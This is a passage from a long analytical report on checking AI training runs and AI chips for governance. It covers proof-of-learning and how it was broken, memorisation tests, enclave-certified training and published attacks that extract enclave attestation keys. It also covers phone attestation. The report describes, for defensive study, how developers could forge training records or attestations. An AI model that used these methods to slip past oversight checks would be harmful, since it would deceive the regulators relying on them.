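However, a transcript covers only the run that the developer declares. Suppose a company owns 20,000 chips and proves that a declared run used 15,000 of them for three months. The proof doesn't cover the other 5,000, how the 15,000 were used afterwards, or chips in a building that the inspector doesn't know about. To rule out a forbidden run, the inspector has to know about every chip and account for its time.

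Proof about declared training runs may be enough for a regulator, which can refuse to let a company sell a model that lacks a valid attestation. Such proof does little for a state worried about a rival's secret military model, because the rival would never submit that model for attestation.

### Proof-of-learning

The oldest approach is to repeat part of the training run. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes such a scheme, designed to settle who owns a model and to check work done by hired computers.

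1. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint every *k* steps and records the settings, the data used in each step and a hash of that data.
2. The developer encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a date.
3. The verifier tests whether the starting weights look random. Partly trained weights fail this test quickly. In the experiments, one network failed after about seven steps and another after a single step.
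4. For each epoch (one pass through the data), the verifier calculates how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and picks the *Q* largest moves.
5. For each of these, the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the *k* steps with the recorded data and compares the result with the later checkpoint. The record passes if the distance between the two is below a tolerance, δ.

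The verifier needs a tolerance because the same training step gives slightly different results on different hardware, or even on the same hardware twice. These differences build up. When Jia and colleagues repeated one step at a time, the error was about 0.1% of the distance between two separately trained models. When they repeated an entire 200-epoch run from the same starting weights, it was more than 95%, so the copy ended up almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. The tolerance therefore has to satisfy:

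largest honest error < δ ≪ distance between unrelated models

This is possible only if the checkpoints are close enough together. Software settings that remove some of the randomness cut the full-run error to 57% for the smaller network but did not help the larger one. They also slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.

For a given *Q*, the less training the verifier repeats, the more checkpoints the developer has to store. If an epoch has *S* steps, the developer saves *S*/*k* checkpoints and the verifier repeats a fraction *Qk*/*S* of the training, so the product of the two is always *Q*. With *Q* = 1, the verifier repeats only 1% of the run if the developer saves 100 checkpoints per epoch, but all of it if the developer saves one per epoch, which Jia and colleagues describe as common practice.

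### What the first experiments tested

Jia and colleagues trained two image classifiers on standard sets of 50,000 tiny pictures. They then considered a thief who has the finished weights and wants to fake a training record using less computation than training took. They tried several ways to do this, and all failed.

One way to fake a training record was to run training backwards from the stolen weights. Each backward step took at least as much computation as a forward one, and the final weights did not look like a random start. Another way was to train a new model briefly from a random start and join that record to one that begins with the stolen model. The weights changed much more at the join than in any step of genuine training, so checking the largest change in each epoch found it. Checking the same number of steps at random would have found it once in 390 attempts.

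These are fair tests, but the scheme's designers also designed all the attacks. Its security rested partly on a conjecture that running training backwards can never take less computation than training. The paper also mentioned an untested weakness. A thief who knew the value of *Q* could include that many large but valid moves in every epoch, and the verifier would use all its checks on them.

### How others broke it

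In 2022, Zhang and colleagues published ways to produce false records with less computation than training requires. Later that year, Fang, Jia and colleagues went further in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. Its eight authors included all seven people who had proposed the original scheme.

Fang and colleagues dispute parts of the earlier attack by Zhang and colleagues. One of the two methods in that attack never worked for either team. The other used altered training data that barely moved the weights, so the false steps fell within the tolerance. Fang and colleagues found that this depended on letting the cheat choose the spacing between checkpoints, which the verifier should set. When they made both the spacing and the tolerance about ten times smaller, they could not get the attack to work.

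But they agree that the scheme is insecure, and they found attacks that needed less computation and worked across different settings. These attacks exploited two general weaknesses. A single fixed tolerance was too loose for some steps, and the rule for choosing which steps to check was predictable, so a cheat could steer the verifier towards valid steps.

Fang and colleagues also proposed making the tolerance depend on the size of each update. This stops every attack known at the time, including their own, but they could not show that it stops all attacks. Nobody knows how to pick a small set of steps to check that guarantees the rest are genuine, or whether someone who has the finished weights can always find a false path to them using little compute. They conclude that a provably secure version requires a better theory of how deep learning works.

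I think this history is more encouraging than the title of their paper suggests, because each attack exposed a specific flaw that designers could then address. It also shows that the 2021 experiments could provide little evidence about cheats that the researchers who ran them had not thought of.

### Transcripts for regulators

A regulator has a harder problem than a court deciding who owns a model, because the regulator is checking the developer, who has the real training record and may want to hide some of the data. Choi and colleagues point out that proof-of-learning only had to stop cheats who use less computing than the original training run, whereas a developer facing a ban might be willing to use more.

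Shavit's plan combines transcripts with inspections. At random moments, about once every ten days, a chip's firmware would copy the part of the model in its memory and store a hash of it. Inspectors would later collect hashes from a sample of chips and ask for a transcript that leads to the weights behind each hash. They would also check the chips for signs of tampering.

The number of inspections needed depends on what share of the chips took part in the forbidden run. Suppose a company with 100,000 H100s exceeds a limit by about 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. That takes around 3,800 chips running at full speed. About 95% of them would have stored at least one hash in that time, so a chip picked at random has a 3.6% chance of holding evidence of the run. Inspecting 63 chips every 30 days, or roughly 770 a year, gives a 90% chance of finding at least one that does. For a world with 10 million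 faster chips, Shavit estimates 232,000 inspections a year and about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

These numbers are modest, but nobody had built the system, and Shavit presents it as a high-level design with open problems. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. Others do unrelated work such as climate modelling, which firmware cannot easily distinguish from training, so some chips would have to be exempt. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the owner lets inspectors monitor. The plan also needs a reliable method for recognising false transcripts, and no such method existed yet.

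### Checking the training data

Choi and colleagues addressed that missing part. Their method still allows some segments of the run to be repeated, but adds tests that take less compute for the rest.

The method first takes away some of the developer's choices. A hash of the whole dataset, combined with a number the developer picks, determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character anywhere in the dataset changes both completely. This makes it very hard to choose convenient starting weights, or to design data that pushes the weights in a chosen direction at a particular step.

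The next test relies on memory. Models are unusually good at predicting data they have just seen, and the effect fades as training continues. For each piece of data, the verifier calculates:

memorisation = average error on unseen data − error on this piece

A model's memorisation of the data it trained on just before a genuine checkpoint should peak at that checkpoint. Fabricated checkpoints, such as those made by averaging two real ones, don't show this pattern. The verifier needs to test only about 1% of the data.

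If a segment looks suspicious, the verifier reruns it. The verifier then calculates the error by dividing the distance between the rerun and reported checkpoints by the average distance the weights moved in the two versions. If the weights moved 10 units both times and ended up 0.5 units apart, the error is 5%. The tolerance therefore depends on how far the weights moved, which addresses one of the weaknesses in proof-of-learning.

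The main experiments used a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion tokens with four Nvidia A40 GPUs. The tests detected records that joined two separate runs and records with invented intermediate checkpoints. They could also detect when the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the declared data in a segment.

Undeclared data is harder to find, because the verifier cannot test a model's memory of text the verifier has never seen. Repeating a segment did reveal the extra data in the experiments, but the verifier first has to pick the right segment, so a developer who adds a modest amount of data to only a few segments can escape detection. The method also cannot detect copyright violations, or small changes that plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a secret input triggers). It does not cover reinforcement learning, where the model produces the data during training.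 This is a serious gap, because leading developers use a lot of reinforcement learning.

Choi and colleagues estimate that the new tests take 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any repeated segments. Their training run had 18 segments, so repeating one takes another 5.6%, over four times as much as all the other tests together.

The verifier must also see the data, code and weights, which no leading developer is likely to hand over. Shavit suggests doing the checks on a separate cluster that both sides trust, as do Baker and colleagues. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that testing for data and code designed to fool partial recomputation was still an open problem.

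### Certificates signed by hardware

Another approach uses secure hardware to certify the training run as it happens, so that nobody has to repeat it. In 2023, the French company Mithril Security announced AICert, an open-source tool that does this. It uses a trusted platform module, a small security chip found in many ordinary computers, to sign a certificate linking hashes of the training code, the data and the finished weights. Anyone who downloads the model can check that its hash matches the one in the certificate.

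AICert addresses where a model came from, but somebody still has to inspect the data and code to judge whether the data was safe. A trusted platform module offers weaker protection than an enclave because it records which software the machine started but does not block the operator's access during training.

Running the whole job inside an enclave closes that gap in principle. The enclave hashes the data as it loads it, runs an approved program and signs the result. The verifier then doesn't need a tolerance or a second cluster. But anyone who extracted an attestation key could certify a run that never took place.

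*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that only the newest systems, such as those with Nvidia's B200, fully support enclaves across both CPUs and GPUs, and that enclaves on the H100 and H200 slow training considerably.

### The September 2026 prototype for older GPUs

Ge and colleagues built a system that needs an enclave only on the CPU, so it works with GPUs that don't have one. They use it to certify differentially private training, which adds random noise to limit what a model can reveal about any one person in its data. The noise makes models less accurate, so a company has a reason to claim that it added noise when it didn't.

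The GPU calculates each gradient and sends it to the enclave. The enclave waits until it has the gradient, then decides at random and in secret whether to check that step by repeating the calculation. It adds the noise itself and keeps the official copy of the model. If a check fails, the run ends without a certificate.

With a 10% chance of checking each step, the chance of catching a company that cheats on *M* steps is:

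1 − 0.9ᴹ

This gives 99.5% for 50 steps, but only 41% for five and 10% for one.

Because the steps to check are chosen at random, a cheat cannot steer the checks towards honest steps, which was possible with proof-of-learning. The prototype also handles the tolerance better. A CPU and a GPU never produce exactly the same results, so the check must allow small differences, and a cheat could stay below any fixed limit by making a small change at every step. The enclave therefore keeps a running total of the differences in the steps it checks and stops the run if the total gets too high.

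On language tasks, all this made training 4.4% to 14.9% slower, whereas training entirely in the CPU enclave took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long. The hardware helps explain the low overhead. If the CPU is about 8.5 times slower than the GPU and repeats a tenth of the steps, it is busy for about 85% of the GPU's running time and can just keep up. But the prototype gave 64 virtual processors to a single GPU, while in a typical AI server eight GPUs share two CPUs. Each GPU would then have less checking capacity, so the enclave would have to check less often.

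Ge and colleagues also tested cheating by replacing some of the gradients with forged ones that pull the model towards a version trained without noise. With 50 forged steps, accuracy or text quality improved by less than one point on every task but one, where it rose by about 2.3 points. More forged steps could help a lot when the privacy setting was weak. In one image recognition test, 120 forged steps raised accuracy from 72% to 85%. At a checking rate of 2%, the lower of the two used for that task, a company that forged this many steps would still have about a 9% chance of escaping detection.

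They acknowledge that their attacks do not cover every possibility. For governance, a developer who needs to cheat on only a few training steps, for example to plant a backdoor, may be more worrying. Random checks are weak against this, though even a 10% chance of being caught may deter a developer who would lose its licence.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check that someone carried out a calculation correctly, without seeing the inputs. It would avoid the main drawbacks of the other approaches, because the verifier would not have to see the data, trust a chip maker or guess which steps to repeat.

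To prove how it trained a model, the developer first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the data and the starting weights without revealing them. Software then turns each training step into a large system of equations. The developer produces a short proof that some set of hidden numbers, consistent with the commitment, satisfies all of them. The proof covers every step, and the equations fix how every number is rounded, so a dishonest developer has no rounding tolerance to exploit.

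The drawback is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. Ge and colleagues report that it can exceed 1,000 times the computation needed for training, even for models with only 10 million weights, a twelfth the size of the GPT-2 model that Choi and colleagues used. At that rate, a run that normally takes a day would take almost three years. The amount of computation also grows with the size of the model and the number of training steps.

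Researchers are still working on faster proofs, including VeriDP, a 2026 system for differentially private training. But a thousandfold overhead is infeasible for a leading model, since it would take as much computing as training a thousand such models. Zero-knowledge proofs of training are therefore the furthest of these approaches from use, although they are the most convincing in theory.

### How far the prototypes are from a leading model

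| Work | Largest model tested | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Image classifier (ResNet-50) | Depends on how many steps the verifier repeats |
| Choi and colleagues | GPT-2, 124 million weights | 1.3% of training, plus any repeated segments |
| Ge and colleagues | RoBERTa-large, about 355 million weights | 4.4% to 14.9% longer training on language tasks |
| Zero-knowledge proofs, as Ge and colleagues report | 10 million weights | Over 1,000 times the cost of training |

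RoBERTa-large is the biggest model in the table, but Ge and colleagues trained only a small set of weights added to it, and none of their timed runs lasted longer than about 41 minutes. The GPT-2 run took the most computation. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so that run needed about 6 × 124 million × 8.8 billion, or 6.5 × 10¹⁸, operations. The EU's threshold is about 1.5 million times higher.

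Leading models are well past that threshold. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) states that developers of these models typically use more than 100,000 H100s. If 100,000 of them ran for 90 days at 40% of full speed, they would carry out about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, almost 50 million times as many as the GPT-2 run, which they could repeat in about a sixth of a second. Today's largest runs are probably bigger still, because the computing used for leading models doubles about every six months, according to an estimate Ansari cites.

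The methods could still work despite this large gap. Choi and colleagues argue that the compute the methods need grows no faster than the compute needed for training. They also found that the memorisation effect was clearer in larger models, up to one with a billion weights.

But 1.3% of a huge run is still a lot of computing. In the 90-day example, it equals 1,300 H100s working for the whole 90 days. If the run had 18 segments, repeating one would keep all 100,000 chips busy for five days. With more frequent checkpoints, each segment would take less computing to repeat, but the developer would have to store more checkpoints. Large runs also have more disruptions than small ones. Chips fail, and engineers restart the run or change its settings partway through, so even an honest developer's transcript would contain jumps that a verifier has to distinguish from cheating.

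In April 2026, Ansari rated proof of training as "requires R&D", a category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Several small prototypes do work, so the rating is too harsh if taken literally. But it seems right for what a regulator would need to do, which is check a leading developer's training run when that developer wants to hide something.

Blackwell has reduced one obstacle that Ansari describes, the lack of enclaves that cover several GPUs. Ansari expects the least mature hardware mechanisms to need 18 months to four years of development, and then another four years before enough chips have them. Methods that rely on saved checkpoints need no new chips, so they could start sooner if developers agree to keep the records and somebody pays for the cluster to check them.

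## Demonstrations that broke secure enclaves

Hardware-signed training certificates, like several of the other mechanisms, depend on an attestation key that the machine's owner cannot extract. In September and October 2025, academic researchers published WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, three attacks on secure enclaves. Two extracted attestation keys from Intel servers with equipment that cost under $1,000.

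All three demonstrations used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's memory and the slot it plugs into, so the attacker has to open the machine. An enclave encrypts what it writes to memory, but *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that on current servers the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result as long as the key is unchanged. Repeated patterns can therefore reveal the data.

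Researchers had attacked enclaves through the memory connection before. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020), Lee, Jung and colleagues monitored this connection to learn which parts of memory an enclave was using. The later attacks differ mainly in cost. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, says that earlier work put the cost of equipment for monitoring the connection at around $170,000.

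### WireTap and Battering RAM

In the WireTap attack, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted the attestation key from SGX, Intel's older enclave design. They needed physical access to a server and second-hand electronics worth less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an employee of a blockchain company that uses enclaves, states that the extraction took under 45 minutes. The researchers then used a forged report to join the test version of a blockchain network, which sent them one of its central secrets.

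Battering RAM extracted sensitive data from protected memory. KU Leuven, where some of the paper's authors work, announced that the attack used a module costing less than 50 euros and worked on both Intel and AMD servers. The university says that a data centre's maintenance staff could carry it out without leaving a trace.

Both attacks worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. Intel says they were specific to its third-generation Xeon processors, so a regulator could have responded by accepting reports only from newer machines. TechRadar described systems with DDR5, the current type, as less vulnerable to these exact methods. The type of memory mattered for AI because an H100 paired with an Intel processor needs TDX, Intel's newer enclave design, for confidential computing (Nertney, 2023, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*). TDX arrived with the fourth-generation Xeons, which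 use DDR5.

### TEE.fail

Four weeks after WireTap, mostly the same team published TEE.fail, an attack that works on DDR5 memory. The attack needed physical access to the machine and control of its operating system, both of which an owner has. Chuang and colleagues built their interposer for under $1,000 with tweezers, simple soldering irons and second-hand parts. The results differed between the three chip makers.

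- **Intel:** They extracted the key that certifies a machine's attestation keys. The machine was fully updated, and Intel's system gave it the highest trust rating. With this key they could sign a report about any software, on any computer. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed.
- **AMD:** They extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine on a Zen 5 server chip, despite a new AMD feature that hides encrypted data from the machine's host. They do not report extracting AMD's own attestation key.
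- **Nvidia:** They took no key from a GPU. Instead, they presented a genuine Nvidia report from another computer as their own, alongside a forged Intel report. Two applications, one for hosting programming notebooks and one for using a language model, then passed Nvidia attestation while their workloads ran with no enclave protection.

The Nvidia result was possible because the researchers had forged the CPU's report. The GPU's report shows only that a genuine GPU is in the right state somewhere, so the user relies on the CPU's report to confirm that this GPU is the one handling the data.

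These were laboratory demonstrations too, and the researchers attacked machines they controlled. But an owner who wants to cheat is in the same position.

### What the makers promise

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* says the company released fixes in December 2025 for a different flaw that also required physical access, even though it considered that flaw outside its threat model too.

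Nertney lists protection against "basic physical attacks" among the goals of Nvidia's H100 and says that interposers on memory connections must not leak data or code. But according to the same paper, the H100 relies on the CPU makers' protections for data in the server's main memory. Nvidia's goal therefore depended on Intel and AMD resisting an attack that both companies exclude from their threat models.

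The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) rejects the makers' defence, writing in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

Excluding physical attacks is more reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer, who mostly worries about hackers, other customers and curious administrators, all of whom attack through software. A stranger would have to get past guards and biometric checks to install an interposer in a large provider's data centre. If the provider ordered the attack, several employees would know and might talk. These safeguards don't protect a verifier when the prover owns the data centre and employs its staff.

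Some blockchain networks let anyone run a server and rely on attestation to keep the operators honest. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest server operator on one of them, BuilderNet, could steal its configuration secrets and profit from seeing other people's transactions early, without being detected. Since the disclosure, several networks have begun to check that servers are in a trusted cloud, or to admit only specific processors. A regulator checking a suspected smuggler can't limit itself to trusted operators in this way, because the suspect is the operator.

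### Which mechanisms need the key to survive

A chip location check relies on the GPU's own key, which must stay secret for as long as the chip is under control, even though the prover holds the chip. None of the three attacks extracted that key. Borrowing a report from another GPU, as in TEE.fail, doesn't defeat the check either, because the verifier expects a fresh, timed signature from one particular chip.

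A design that let the server's CPU sign instead would be vulnerable. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the time for the TEE.fail attack at about 15 minutes. At that rate, a smuggler could extract the keys from 1,000 servers, which would hold 8,000 GPUs at eight per server, in about 250 hours.

The interposer cannot reach the GPU's key, because the H100 keeps the key in its own silicon and its memory inside the chip's package. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it is unclear how well existing AI chips' signing functions would resist attack, and that new chips could be needed. Tee and Happel's fingerprint would not need a stored key, but nobody has tested it against someone trying to cheat.

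**Testing models in enclaves.** The risk from physical attacks depends on who can touch the machine. In the Gemini pilot, Google vouched for its own machine, so it could have cheated without an interposer. TEE.fail matters more for the proposed remedy, in which Intel's service checks the processor's report instead. A report signed with a key extracted from a genuine, updated Intel machine would probably pass that check too.

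Running the enclave in a cloud that belongs to neither party solves most of this, but only if the evaluator can verify that the enclave is in that cloud. Otherwise, the developer could buy one used server, extract its key and forge a report from its own office. The evaluator therefore depends on the keys staying secret in every machine of that type that the developer could obtain, not just the one in the test. The developer faces a similar risk if the evaluator supplies the machine, because the developer's model weights are then exposed.

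Training attestation, which relies on certificates signed by hardware, is the mechanism most exposed to stolen keys. Faking location checks would require a separate key for each chip, but one stolen key could certify any number of false training runs unless the verifier accepts certificates only from registered machines and accounts for each machine's time. Ge and colleagues' prototype relies on a CPU enclave, the component that TEE.fail broke.

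Neither zero-knowledge proofs nor methods that repeat part of the training on a trusted cluster depend on a key that the developer holds. This is a good reason to keep working on both, despite their costs.

### Revocation and new hardware

The maker normally responds to a stolen key by revoking its certificate, but it has to know which key leaked. An owner who extracts a key to cheat won't report it, and a careful forgery looks the same as a genuine attestation. Sakurai notes that even when someone reports a compromised machine, the maker may take time to revoke its certificate.

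The maker could instead revoke the certificates of every vulnerable machine. But Chuang and colleagues say their results affect nearly all server enclaves on hardware that was commercially available when they wrote, so most of the owners who lost their certificates would be honest.

Intel told the researchers that a software update could not fix the memory encryption, which is done in hardware. Better encryption is possible, since Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers encrypted the same data differently on each write and so resisted this kind of attack. But those enclaves protected at most 512 MB of memory, while the server version supports up to 1 TB, and Intel dropped the older design partly because it was slow. In September 2026, Sakurai judged that waiting for a robust hardware fix was not realistic.

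### Tying a machine to a known data centre

Most of the recent work therefore tries to prove that an enclave is somewhere an attacker cannot reach. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called Data Center Execution Assurance, which combines the processor's report with a second one from the server's trusted platform module. The cloud provider vouches for that module with a certificate. The verifier checks that both reports describe the same machine, so an attacker cannot pair a report from a server at home with one from a real data centre.

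Rezabek and colleagues built this prototype on Intel machines rented from Google and formally proved that it stops such combinations. The proof assumes that the attacker controls the software but never touches the hardware, and that the provider's facilities are trustworthy.

Google offers a simpler check that works now. Every Intel report comes with a certificate that contains an identifier for the processor, and anyone can look up that identifier in Google's public registry to see whether the processor belongs to Google. Flashbots, a company that runs enclaves for blockchain users, has already added this check to its verification software. The registry covers only Google's machines.

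A forger cannot easily get around this, because a stolen key comes with a certificate for the machine it was stolen from. Someone who extracts a key from a server in a basement can sign anything with it, but the identifier will still be that server's.

Intel also supplies software that lets any owner sign a statement listing the processors they own, but it works only for Intel's enclaves. Sakurai's proposal does much the same for Intel, AMD and Arm processors and adds only a few milliseconds to a check. It too is a prototype, and the Arm part ran in an emulator because no suitable hardware was on sale.

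All these schemes require the verifier to trust whoever controls the building. They suit an evaluation on a neutral cloud, but are of little use for the Gemini arrangement, where the registry would only confirm that the machine belongs to Google. They are useless for a smuggled chip, because no trustworthy data centre operator will vouch for it.

Trusting the provider also works poorly between rival states. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that a government can secretly order a provider to cooperate. It adds that in 2023 US authorities issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to disclose the demand. A state that doubts another's compliance with a treaty would have to assume that the other's data centres obey their government.

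### Attacks through software in 2026

Physical security also does not stop attacks that need no physical access, and researchers published two of these against AMD's enclaves in 2026. One of them, Fabricked, requires control of the motherboard's firmware. According to Tom's Hardware, it lets a malicious cloud host read protected memory and forge attestation reports. The attack falls within AMD's threat model, which assumes that the host's firmware is hostile.

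Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used full control of a server's software and firmware to extract the root secret from an older chip, an AMD EPYC Milan processor. Milan was the first generation with AMD's current enclave design. With the secret, they could forge a valid report for any firmware version. Updating the firmware would not restore trust in such a chip, because the secret is permanent. AMD also issues keys that tie a report to a particular cloud provider, but the channel that delivers them to the chip depends on the same secret.

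The Milan secret was stored in fuses on the silicon, as the H100's key is, so extracting the H100's key might not require opening the chip. But the two chips have different designs, so the Milan result does not show that the H100's key can be extracted.

### Tamper-evident enclosures

If the prover has to keep the machine, the remaining option is to make physical tampering visible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* groups seals, special packaging and video surveillance under tamper-evident chips and rates their feasibility as high, with one to five years of work needed. It adds that they help detect violators but do not prevent tampering, so someone has to enforce the rules. Enclosures that stop an intruder are harder to design, and the paper lists this among the key difficulties for more ambitious hardware.

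Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a trusted authority could vouch for machines outside the cloud by combining attestation with tamper-evident enclosures and intrusion records, but they did not build such a system.

The main uncertainty is how well a seal would resist a state. A forum comment on *Some hard problems with anti tampering and their relevance for GPU off-switches* says that stopping a state from opening and reclosing a box without a visible change "seems maybe very hard, or maybe a solved problem". A red team could help settle this by trying to open and reclose sealed servers before an inspection.

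To stop an interposer, the seal would have to enclose the server's memory modules as well as the GPUs. Technicians replace modules that fail, so an inspector would have to attend each repair or reseal the server afterwards.

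## Attestation in phones

Nobody has spent years running a seal, a location check or a training certificate across a whole fleet of AI chips, so evidence from long-term, large-scale use has to come from other devices. Phones are the largest case. Google has required new Android phones to support hardware attestation since Android 8, released in 2017. Google says apps now make over 20 billion checks a day with Play Integrity, its service for judging whether a phone and an app are genuine.

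### How an app checks a phone

An app's developer can get a signed statement from the phone's hardware. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* describes the process.

1. The app's server sends a nonce.
2. The app asks the phone to create a new key pair in its keystore, a protected area that signs with keys but does not release them.
3. The keystore issues a certificate for the new key and signs it with the phone's attestation key. The certificate contains the nonce and describes the phone, including its latest security update and whether it started with approved software.
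4. The app passes the certificate to the server, with the chain that connects it to Google's root certificate. The server does the checking, because a compromised phone could simply approve itself.
5. The server looks up every certificate in the chain on a revocation list that Google publishes, and decides what to allow.

Most phones run the keystore on the main processor but isolate it from the operating system, which protects the keys against hostile software. A stronger version, StrongBox, uses a dedicated security processor that is also meant to resist physical attack. In *DroidCCT*, Moghimi, Mihai and colleagues (2026) surveyed Android devices for Google in 2024 and found StrongBox in 8.7% of premium devices, 7.2% of mid-range ones and 0.2% of cheap ones. Most of the evidence from Android attestation therefore comes from hardware that was not designed to withstand physical attack by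 its owner.

Few developers use key attestation directly. *KeyDroid* (2025) found that apps request it for 0.98% of the keys they create. Use was even lower in January 2021, when a scan of 112,886 apps found five that used it.

Play Integrity does the work for developers. Google's servers collect evidence from the phone and return a signed verdict. According to Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*, a phone with a recent version of Android can earn three grades:

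- **Basic:** it is a physical Android device, but its software may be modified.
- **Device:** it is a genuine, certified device running its maker's approved system.
- **Strong:** it also has security updates from the past year.

Google stresses that the service itself does not block anyone. The app's server might refuse a phone that earns only the basic grade, ask its user for more proof of identity, or group it with other such phones in a multiplayer game.

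### Replacing SafetyNet

Play Integrity is Google's second service of this kind. *AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026) dates the first, SafetyNet, to 2017. SafetyNet relied on developers to create and check nonces on their own servers, and attackers could bypass it in apps that did this on the phone. Google launched Play Integrity in February 2022 and shut SafetyNet down in January 2025.

Many developers did not switch from SafetyNet to Play Integrity. In April 2025, MacDonald and Herwig collected 125,421 apps and searched their code for signs of either service. About 90% had neither. Of the 1,326 banking apps that had at least one, 1,005 referred only to SafetyNet, which had stopped working three months earlier. They infer that these apps either never relied on the check for anything important or let users in when it failed. Government apps were even slower to switch. Only nine of 814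 had moved from SafetyNet to Play Integrity, and more than half had not been updated in over two and a half years.

This method finds code in an app but doesn't show whether the app runs it, and many apps have little to protect. Popular apps did better, and about 70% of those with either service used Play Integrity. Still, even when a check works on the phone, the organisation that should act on the result may ignore it. A location check on AI chips would have the same weakness if nobody followed up on failures.

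### The 2025 switch to hardware evidence

Play Integrity originally relied on both hardware and software evidence. Google (2024) announced in December 2024 that it would require hardware-backed evidence on Android 13 and later. Developers could opt in at once, and everyone else switched automatically in May 2025.

Google estimated that the change would make about 0.4% of responses lose the device grade and about 14.5% lose the strong grade, which now required recent security updates. These losses are small for such a large change because the phones already contained the necessary hardware. But 0.4% of a billion phones is four million, and the estimate does not separate modified phones from unmodified ones that failed for other reasons.

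In *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration*, Elliott and Lynch (2025) advise developers to collect verdicts for a while without acting on them, then tighten enforcement gradually and be ready to help legitimate users who fail the checks. Google Play can show these users a prompt that fixes common problems. A regulator could introduce chip checks in the same way.

Elliott and Lynch, both Google product managers, also report that apps using Play Integrity features see 80% less unauthorised use on average than other apps. This is weak evidence that the check itself works, because developers who adopt it probably take other precautions too, and such a comparison cannot include unauthorised use that nobody detected.

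### Faults that appear only at scale

Moghimi and colleagues also used Play Integrity to test the keystores of about 600 million devices over two months. Creating an elliptic-curve key, a common type of signing key, failed about once in 1,000 attempts. Excluding groups of devices with unusually high error rates, it failed about once in 20,000.

Some faults affected only particular chips. On seven models from Google and Qualcomm, importing an elliptic-curve key into StrongBox seemed to fail every time. On 16 models from Unisoc, some signatures contained blocks of zeros, which the company confirmed as a vulnerability. Some of the faulty software had been in use for years.

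A small trial on one phone model would probably have missed most of this. The fingerprinting test on AI chips used only 24 H200s from one cloud provider. AI chips come in far fewer varieties than phones, which should help, but a fault in one firmware version could still make thousands of genuine chips fail attestation at once.

### Apple's App Attest

Many companies handle Android's evidence, whereas Apple designs its own chips, writes the operating system and runs the attestation service. Apple has each app create a key in Apple's Secure Enclave, a security processor rather than the kind of enclave that can run an AI model. Apple certifies the key, and the app signs its requests with it. As with Android, the app's own server sends the challenge and checks the answer.

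Apple writes that App Attest "can't definitively pinpoint" a device with a compromised operating system, and recommends using the result as one part of a wider assessment of risk. Apple's *Assessing fraud risk* describes an extra signal, an approximate count of how many times an app has attested new keys on one device. A high count may mean that one compromised device is serving many copies of the app.

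Nvidia's position is closer to Apple's than to Google's, since it designs the GPU, writes the firmware and runs the verification service. It should therefore avoid some of the trouble that Google has had with other companies' factories. But Apple's caution suggests that a company that controls the whole system still needs other evidence.

### Leaked keys

On older Android phones, manufacturers install the attestation key at the factory, and some have failed to protect it. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains that factories are supposed to encrypt each key so that only the intended phone can use it. Development tools also accept unencrypted keys for testing. When a manufacturer ships phones with unencrypted keys, someone can copy one and use it to make a modified phone look genuine.

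Revoking an attestation key is awkward because phones share keys. Android's rules require this so that a key cannot identify one person's phone. Unplugged's *Keys and credentials*, a copy of those rules, lists a single key for every 100,000 phones of a model as one acceptable arrangement. Revoking a leaked key can therefore make 100,000 uncompromised phones fail attestation.

Google's first revocation system put the address of a revocation list inside each certificate. Google (2019) found this too inflexible and replaced it with one public list. Google now finds leaked keys by analysing attestation data, searching social media and taking reports from researchers. It says it typically revokes a key within several days of discovering the leak, but may wait longer if many phones would be affected or if it can first give them new keys. During a problem with hardware keys, Play Integrity can issue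 temporary verdicts based on other evidence.

A-SIT Plus, whose software checks attestations, describes a black market in leaked keys. Community reports suggest that most of these keys last from a few days to a couple of weeks once many people are using them, so revocation works against widespread abuse. It is harder to know how long a key lasts when its holder uses it sparingly, because no figures include undiscovered leaks.

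Google's long-term fix is remote key provisioning. The factory records only a public key, and the phone later receives short-lived certificates over the internet. Google says the known leaks do not affect these keys and that it can revoke them for one phone at a time. The change has been slow. Remote provisioning arrived with Android 12 in 2021, and XDA Developers' *Google’s Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13* expected Google to require it a year later. Google says in its current documentation that factory keys end only with phones that launch with Android 16, and older phones will stay in use for years.

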